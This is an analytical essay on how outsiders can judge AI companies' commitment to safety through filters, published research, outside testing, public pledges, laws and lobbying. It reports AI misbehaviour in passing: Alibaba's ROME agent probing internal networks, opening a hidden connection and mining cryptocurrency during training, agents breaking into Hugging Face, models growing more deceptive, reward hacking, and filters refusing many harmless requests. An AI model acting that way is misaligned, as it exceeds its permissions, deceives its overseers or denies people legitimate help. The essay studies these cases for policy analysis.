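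Anthropic's filters against biological weapons may be a better signal, though they attract less attention. A filter that misses almost no dangerous requests will also block many harmless ones. Suppose that ten in every million biology requests are malicious and that the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 honest requests to stop ten malicious ones. Amodei writes that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is and that competitors sometimes use this to sell against it. Customers can check how restrictive Claude is, and Anthropic bears the cost in lost business every day. A company might also want strict filters for fear of lawsuits after an attack, but Anthropic's rivals face the same legal risk and have apparently chosen looser ones.

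Amodei listed the filters, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon among nine costly decisions from the past year. He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, whose list of nine items included $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei said Anthropic's strategy works better when the company is at the frontier, so he regards much of that spending as part of the same plan. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that Amodei's decisions came at substantial cost but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled the company to make them.

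Neither list can settle the matter, because each man chose the examples that suited him. A large company makes hundreds of decisions a year in which safety and revenue conflict, and even a fairly careless one could find nine in which it put safety first. An observer would learn more from a random sample of such decisions.

### Delays at Chinese companies

All the companies that held back models in the cases above are American. A Chinese company that withheld a model for safety reasons might not announce it, and delays at Chinese companies can have other causes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Chinese rules also require public AI services to pass a government review before launch, so a late release may be due to the regulator.

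Delays also have different consequences for companies that give their models away. When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without paying DeepSeek, so *D* is smaller than for a company that sells all access to its models. A two-month delay would hurt DeepSeek's reputation and user numbers more than its revenue. Keeping the weights secret on safety grounds might even make money, because customers would then have to pay DeepSeek to use the model. A Chinese developer of open models may therefore gain sales by closing one for stated safety reasons, whereas an American company that keeps a model off the market for safety gives up sales. The Chinese developer's safety claim would be more convincing if it also kept the model off its own paid service.

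## Published research and outside testing

Anyone can read a published safety paper, whereas outsiders have to guess how many weeks a company delayed a launch. The paper is partly a signal, because it took researchers' time and chips that could have gone into products. It is also direct evidence, since readers can judge whether the method works and whether the problem is worth solving.

Outside researchers can check more of a paper's claims when the model's weights are public. If Alibaba describes an experiment on such a model, another laboratory can repeat it. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so readers have to take much of a paper about Claude's inner workings on trust.

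### How a safety paper can mislead

A paper on making models follow instructions is weak evidence that a company prioritizes safety, since that work also helps sales. Few customers ask for ways to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, so funding research on this is better evidence.

Benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, can mislead less obviously. Models do better on some safety benchmarks simply because they have become more capable, and researchers use the term "safetywashing" for passing off that improvement as progress on safety. For example, if safety scores across existing models rise by 0.8 points for every extra point of general ability, a new model with 10 more points of ability should score 8 points higher on safety even without any safety work. If it scores 15 points higher, safety work might explain the other 7.

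The square of the correlation between models' safety scores and their ability gives the share of the variation in safety scores that ability can account for. A correlation of 0.9 gives 81 percent, and 0.3 gives 9 percent. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a dashboard of six benchmarks that correlate only weakly with ability, so a company can't do well on them just by building a bigger model.

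Companies can also choose which benchmark to quote. When the Future of Life Institute collected results in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had the best average on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, at 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai's GLM came first on another Stanford benchmark, which measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid. On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where lower scores are better, Claude came first with 34.8, while GLM scored 54.5 and Qwen 56.3. Chinese law gives Alibaba and Z.ai a strong reason to train their models to refuse, which may explain part of the difference in rankings.

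Publishing also helps companies attract staff. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that compares AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that a company's output of safety papers mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there, "not how virtuous the lab is". Many researchers want to publish, so even a company with little interest in safety might let them do so as a cheap perk.

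Readers see only the research a company chooses to release. Stein-Perlman points out that companies sometimes do not let their researchers publish. A company that ran 20 experiments on deception and published the five most reassuring would mislead its readers without stating anything false. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a recipe for a pathogen out of print, but outsiders can rarely tell why a company withheld something. Developers are also becoming less open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University on the 2026 AI Index.

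A company can also stop running a test. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. These trials are slow and do nothing for sales, so running them regularly would be a fairly good signal of a company's commitment to safety. Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and as of June 2026 OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized one since GPT-5. Opus 4.7 had similar results to Opus 4.6 in several other tests, though, so Anthropic might have learned little from repeating the trials.

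### Counting the papers

Stein-Perlman's list of company safety papers ended in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong aims. It leaves out system cards, research on capabilities, and papers on hallucinations (a model's confident errors), which companies have commercial reasons to reduce anyway.

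| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's computing bill almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the company published about five safety papers every three months in both years. The papers may have become more ambitious, more of the work may have stayed private, or most of the extra computing power may have gone to uses other than safety research.

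Paper counts can't settle this because they give a short note by two people the same weight as a year's work by forty people. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke found a falling share of safety work in Anthropic's output. Finke called this equal weighting the biggest fault of the analysis and suggested weighting papers by their number of authors. Stein-Perlman planned to ask researchers to score each paper for quality but gave up because he expected trouble finding scorers. He also thinks a small company deserves more credit than a large one for the same number of papers, but that size is too hard to measure.

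Totals of safety papers also depend on which papers are included. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The summary on IAPS's website gives 61 for the same companies and period.

IAPS found that none of those papers covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies have since taken up the second subject, and by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were mentoring outside researchers in it.

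China's output of AI safety research looks much larger when counted nationally than when counted by company. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the six months before May 2024. At that rate, China would have produced almost 180 papers in a year when the Future of Life Institute found one from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

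The two lists use different criteria, and the institute's leaves out large Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Tencent. But the gap is so wide that universities and state-backed laboratories probably wrote most of the papers. Concordia attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. DeepSeek gives up nothing when a university in Beijing publishes a paper, so the paper is no evidence of DeepSeek's priorities. A company with a count of zero may still do research. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research that goes directly into its products.

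### Admissions that hurt the company

A company that publishes an embarrassing finding about its own model gives stronger evidence that it is careful than one that publishes a reassuring finding, because it had to look for the problem, find it and decide to publish it. Suppose that half of all models have a serious hidden flaw. Careful companies look for it 90 percent of the time and publish what they find 70 percent of the time, while careless ones look 40 percent of the time and publish 30 percent of the time. A careful company would then publish a flaw in 31.5 percent of cases and a careless one in 6 percent. That is a likelihood ratio of 5.25, which would raise an observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50 to 84 percent.

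System cards contain several such admissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, although it found no severe cases. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 4.7 "very low", but higher than for any model before Mythos. It also reported a bug in how its training handled the model's written reasoning. The bug matters because people monitor that reasoning for signs of deception, and readers would not otherwise have known about it.

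xAI, which received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, still reported that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. A modest admission in a system card may therefore be little more than industry custom. Stein-Perlman argued in *AI Lab Watch* in June 2025 that companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support the claims the companies base on them, so a card can contain an honest admission and still draw too comforting a conclusion.

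Some incident reports also benefit the company that publishes them. In 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Critics complained that the report lacked the technical detail outside security experts would need to verify it. The story embarrassed Anthropic, but it also advertised Claude's skill and supported the company's case for keeping advanced AI from China.

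Alibaba's account of its ROME agent, in a 2025 paper introducing its system for training agents, is harder to explain as promotion. During a routine training run, the agent began probing Alibaba's internal networks without being instructed to. It also opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The research team had not noticed, but Alibaba's firewall flagged the traffic, and its engineers matched the alerts to particular stretches of training.

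The disclosure does well on the four questions for judging a signal. It hurt Alibaba's reputation, which matters to a company that sells cloud computing. The paper was about something else, so an indifferent company could easily have left the episode out. Outsiders can read the account but not the firewall's logs, and Alibaba can't undo the disclosure. But the episode also made Alibaba's firewall look good, and researchers may have included it because they found it interesting, without any decision by the company's leaders.

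Alibaba also did not look for the problem, so only its decision to publish counts in its favor. With the rates assumed above, 70 and 30 percent, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.3, and an observer who started at even odds would end at a probability of 70 percent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company a D- overall, though they praised its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity" and one judged that it had handled the incident properly.

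### What Chinese developers publish about tests

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish far less about routine safety tests than the leading American companies do. The institute found no results from tests for biological, cyber or deception risks in DeepSeek's publications on its V4 model or Alibaba's on Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai said it ran its final safety evaluations on the version of GLM-5 that it released, but gave no details of them.

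Z.ai published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The model scored 43.2 percent. Z.ai presented this as a measure of ability, while Anthropic uses CyberGym to judge how dangerous Claude might be. The score is useful to anyone worried about hacking, but publishing it doesn't show that Z.ai was concerned about safety, since a company proud of its coding model would publish it too.

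The record has improved a little since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September. In October it described how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. It also reported that Moonshot's Kimi was curbing cyber offense. All three steps concern what models do, so they are more relevant than a general statement about responsibility.

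Chinese companies also face outside tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which companies to avoid. CAICT added tests for deception and loss of control in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Because the state arranges such tests, a company's inclusion reveals little about its own priorities.

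Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, so Concordia tests these models without a company's permission. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Unlike most developers, DeepSeek also releases intermediate versions from training. Researchers get deeper access to open models than to Claude or GPT, but they get it after release, when the company can no longer withdraw the model.

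### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

In the United States, outside testing before release depends on the developer's consent. The Future of Life Institute compared the testing arrangements for models current in spring 2026.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access before release | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The UK's AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with the model's full reasoning | Not disclosed | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
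| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the British and American government institutes | Up to three weeks, without safety filters | Offered to all; some decline | OpenAI must approve findings from before the release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Up to three weeks, without safety filters | Yes | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |
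| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research and Scale AI | A version without safety training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Of the top three companies, OpenAI used the widest range of outside testers and disclosed the most about its terms with them. It also disclosed that the outside tests ended only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. This is a serious gap, since several of the 2026 break-ins involved unreleased models.

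Payment can influence a tester even if the fee does not depend on the result. If a testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report adds a 10 percent chance of losing the contract, such a report costs the firm $200,000 on average. METR and the two government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI, apart from free use of its models, so they have less reason to soften their reports. But OpenAI says that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so the public may learn less from them than from a paid firm.

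Meta's use of Scale AI does poorly on most of the four questions. Scale AI, which Meta backs, tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests. A company indifferent to safety would also want its chatbot to resist such requests. Outsiders can't see whether Scale AI was free to publish a bad result, and Meta can choose a different tester next time. The result may still be accurate, and the institute reported no such tie between Meta and Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for deception.

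Some companies also invite the public to look for flaws, though this costs them little. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way around its filters, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a way past its protections against biological misuse. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish, as long as they notify it first. xAI pays for ordinary security bugs but not for flaws in how its models behave. The institute found no public program of this kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

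None of the nine companies in the comparison had hired outsiders to check its own safety evaluations. A tester who runs new experiments for three weeks may find flaws that the company missed, but cannot tell whether the company reported its results fairly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during the months of training and internal use that a three-week test misses. In October OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors. By the end of November, METR and others had started work at Anthropic.

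The promise to admit outside evaluators could be a good signal because a careless company has more to hide, and so risks more from an evaluator who can look around and report freely. If the company can veto what the evaluator publishes, that risk disappears and a careless company can safely make the same promise. METR and Redwood published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in October, which suggests that at least some outsiders can report bad news.

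Even a free evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI staff who believe Korbak's account of his firing will be careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

State laws will gradually make outside testing weaker evidence of a company's priorities. California already requires large developers to describe the role of third-party evaluators when they release a new model. From January 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit every year, forbid payment that depends on the outcome, and require the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Hiring an auditor will then reveal nothing about a company's priorities, although the public may learn more from the required audit than it would have from a voluntary one.

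## Public pledges and the price of breaking them

AI companies promised outside testing well before Illinois or California had laws about it. In July 2023, seven American developers told the White House that both outsiders and their own staff would test their models for dangers. Companies have since promised much more, including to stop building any model they could not make safe.

A promise meant to bind a company is informative only if breaking it would harm the company. That depends on who would notice, who would punish the company, and how severely.

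Suppose a company gains goodwill worth 50 by promising to hold back dangerous models. A careless company plans to break the promise if it ever has such a model, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. If outsiders would notice the breach 60% of the time and the punishment would be a loss of 200, the company expects to lose 0.5 × 0.6 × 200 = 60, more than the 50 it would gain, so it does better not to promise. A careful company that means to keep its word expects no punishment, so it can promise if it is willing to accept the delay. If outsiders would notice only 30% of the time, the careless company's expected loss falls to 30 and it promises too. Halving the punishment or the chance of having a dangerous model has the same effect.

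A company can also rewrite its promise before it has to keep it, and call the change an update. If the embarrassment lowers its payoff by only 10, the careless company will promise almost anything.

The wording of a pledge also affects how easily outsiders can tell whether a company has broken it. In a binding pledge, a company says what it will do regardless of what others do, and outsiders can often spot a broken one. In a conditional pledge, it says it will act only if something else happens, often something a rival does, so outsiders must also find out whether the condition was met. In a statement of aims, it names a goal without promising to reach it, so missing the goal breaks no pledge.

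### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

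The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports add up to 8 points out of 48, which is 17 percent.) Among the areas for which the paper gives averages, the next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent, with eight companies scoring zero.

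A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This matters most for model weights, because describing in detail how they are protected may help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three requirements on weights, so some disclosure seems possible.

Some points were easy to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no such content. The researchers also gave Meta credit for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By contrast, only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to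 share non-public information with the government.

Companies therefore did well where a promise matched their commercial interests, and worse where keeping it was expensive or hard to see. The study can't establish how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that followed averaged 45, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and Apple faced no penalty for scoring 13 percent.

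### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

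Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. In February 2025 xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders and took another six months to produce a more complete version, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Z.ai and Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. The British and South Korean governments, which had arranged the commitments, had no means of punishing any of the three.

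In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the commitments closely resemble the Seoul text and probably drew on it. Companies in both promise to test models for severe threats, disclose what models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security. The Chinese companies promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models, but they did not promise to set red lines, meaning risk thresholds they would not cross, which are central to the Seoul text.

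Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks the resemblance is misleading. He points to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They took more than a year to draft, with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. Under these standards, a developer must test its model with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list of 31 risks. Sample questions from a body that helped draft the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models replied with stock statements about government policy and named no programs, while Alibaba's named some.

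Singer's reading of the text is persuasive, and so is Colville's account of what Chinese companies must do in practice. But the standards and the pledge are separate documents, and a company that filters political content may also test for biological risks. Colville says only that the standards are "probably a fair reflection" of what the signatories meant.

Signing the pledge reveals little about any one company's priorities, because China's industry ministry guides the alliance that sponsored it, and an indifferent company might well have signed to stay on good terms with the ministry. State backing could still make the promises harder to break, since they may later become law. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance helped form the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

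### Withdrawing the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the most ambitious pledge any leading developer had made. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a certain level of ability before matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

The older versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. The written policy was therefore always conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

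Version 3.0 keeps some unconditional promises, mainly to maintain protections against people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic moved the most demanding measures, such as protecting its weights from state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also set goals that Anthropic (2026) calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

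Other developers had already allowed themselves similar exceptions. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind made its adoption of some measures depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them. In its 2025 framework, Meta classed a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the industry's retreat as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

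Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could neither call a model safe with confidence nor persuade governments that it was dangerous. American politics had turned against regulation. No company could meet the highest requirements alone, Anthropic said, citing the research institute RAND, which considers the strongest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

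Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argues in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that a rigid rule puts pressure on the people applying it. If declaring a model dangerous would stop the company for years, staff have a strong reason to decide that it is not dangerous. He thinks responsible developers do no good by slowing down alone. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

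The critics complain that Anthropic had benefited from its promise, though few of them wanted it to keep a promise it considered harmful. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in that forum's discussion of Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger says he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never change.

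Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. That is a good defense of Anthropic's honesty in February, but it doesn't restore the value of its promises. Readers of its next promise will know that Anthropic can revise it when keeping it becomes a burden.

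The old policy did affect Anthropic's behavior while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so resistant to attempts to extract help with weapons. Concern about embarrassment inside a company can evidently change how it behaves. Yet in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing model weights.

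Rivals have also broken or strained their own rules. Gallagher, whose Midas Project tracks companies' safety policies, reports that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. No outside body could rule on either company's claim.

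### Did Anthropic pay for it?

Version 3.0 doesn't appear to have cost Anthropic much money. No public figures link lost customers or revenue to the change. The company's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year that spring, by Gallagher's account, and its stock market listing in November broke the record. Downloads of the Claude app surged over the Pentagon dispute within days of the change, which makes any loss of customers hard to detect but also suggests that the public paid more attention to the dispute than to the policy.

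There is little sign that Anthropic lost staff over the new policy either. Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, but he did so seven months later and spoke of the danger of the technology. Some candidates may have turned Anthropic down because of the policy, but outsiders would not know.

Anthropic's grade from the Future of Life Institute was no lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, although the institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Other improvements may have offset it in the grade, but a company reading the results would not conclude that dropping a pledge does much harm to its grade.

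Anthropic lost credibility with people who follow AI safety closely. Zvi now treats its promises as statements of intent, though he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. The six-week delay in November may be too short to count. Still, the promise to pause never led to a pause in the two and a half years it lasted, and Anthropic delayed its next model after giving it up, so the promise was a poor guide to when the company would stop.

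### Promises that depend on others

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival developers called for a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. That morning, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. That evening, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

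Amodei wrote that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of a pause, on stricter conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

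A conditional promise can still be the best one to make. Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, with these payoffs:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A promises to slow down whatever B does, B does best by racing, and A gets 0. If A instead promises to slow down only if B does, B gets 3 by slowing down and 1 by racing, so it slows down too. The conditional promise works only if B believes A and each can see what the other is doing.

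A conditional promise can be a weak signal, because a careless company can safely make one if it expects the condition never to be met. In the earlier calculation, the careless company expected to lose 60 because it saw a 50 percent chance that its promise would come due. If every leading developer in America and China has to agree first, and the company puts the chance of that at 2 percent, it expects to lose only 0.02 × 0.6 × 200 = 2.4, so it will readily make the promise.

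A condition is therefore more informative if it could realistically be met and outsiders could tell when it was. AI Lab Watch recommends that a company promise to act if it is assured that all the other leading developers will too, and explain how they could give that assurance. The September calls were incomplete by that standard, although embedded evaluators might one day supply the assurance. Amodei's version was better than the earlier ones because under it American companies could start slowing down before China agreed to anything.

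Seventeen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge.

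The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally" binding, and Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes the text as thin on details. All five leading American developers signed, including xAI, which had failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment in July, so outsiders can't use the signatures to distinguish among them. Their next actions could be more informative, because people can check whether a company has named an outside evaluator and formed the committee, though nobody has taken on that job.

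### How the law changes the price

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

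The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic would earn that in about 26 minutes at a rate of $20 billion a year. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which could cost far more than the fine. But the law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

Companies can also respond to legal risk by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher objects that it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding measures to its levels of risk. Anthropic's legally binding promises are therefore vaguer than its voluntary ones. Its lawyers may simply have been cautious, as lawyers at a careful company would be too. Even so, a company's promises are better evidence of its intentions when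 it can be fined for breaking them.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise. But an auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will probably find that it complied.

Liability is much greater in a share offering. Under American law, buyers in a public offering can sue the company over a material false statement in its offering documents, without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the difference between the offer price and a later, lower price. If Anthropic's shares fell 10 percent below the offer price because of a false safety claim in those documents, buyers of the $81 billion of stock in its November listing could claim as much as $8.1 billion, or 8,100 times California's maximum fine. The company could reduce the damages by showing that the fall had other causes.

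Securities law makes the precise factual claims in Anthropic's prospectus more credible than the same claims in an essay. It adds little credibility to phrases such as "we prioritize safety", because courts usually treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. It also protects investors' money rather than public safety, so a shareholder who lost nothing when the company neglected its safety tests has no claim, while one who lost money because the company hid an expensive commitment to caution might have one.

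### What companies lobby for

Companies also help decide how high these penalties are. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. A company whose violation caused serious harm could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine would have started at about $10 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred and, after they amended the bill, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

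Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed certain federal or European agreements. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic was not trying to burden small rivals with it. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new of it.

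The companies and their executives have also spent money on politics. Brockman, who signed the White House Accord, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Unlike the pause, the laws it is paying to promote would also apply to its competitors. This fits both its argument that caution works only if everyone practices it and a simple wish to avoid a disadvantage.

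The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their stance on legislation. Support for a law is also imperfect evidence of a commitment to safety. Musk publicly backed SB 1047, but a year later xAI released the coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

A company may oppose a state bill because the bill is badly written or because one national law would be simpler to follow than fifty, so its opposition does not prove that it gives safety low priority. Its position on federal preemption, which would override state laws, is a fairer test. In March 2026 the White House recommended preemption without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A company that objects only to the patchwork of state laws should oppose preemption until Congress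 passes a replacement.

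## What silence can show

If a company says it objects only to the patchwork of state laws but says nothing about preemption, its silence looks suspicious because a sincere company could easily speak up. Economists have worked out when such suspicion is justified.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked what buyers should infer when a seller could prove something good about a product but doesn't. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. He can leave it unlabeled, but any label must be true. If the box held three apples, he could write "at least three" and charge more, so a buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. Every seller with something better to show discloses it,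 so buyers take silence to mean the worst.

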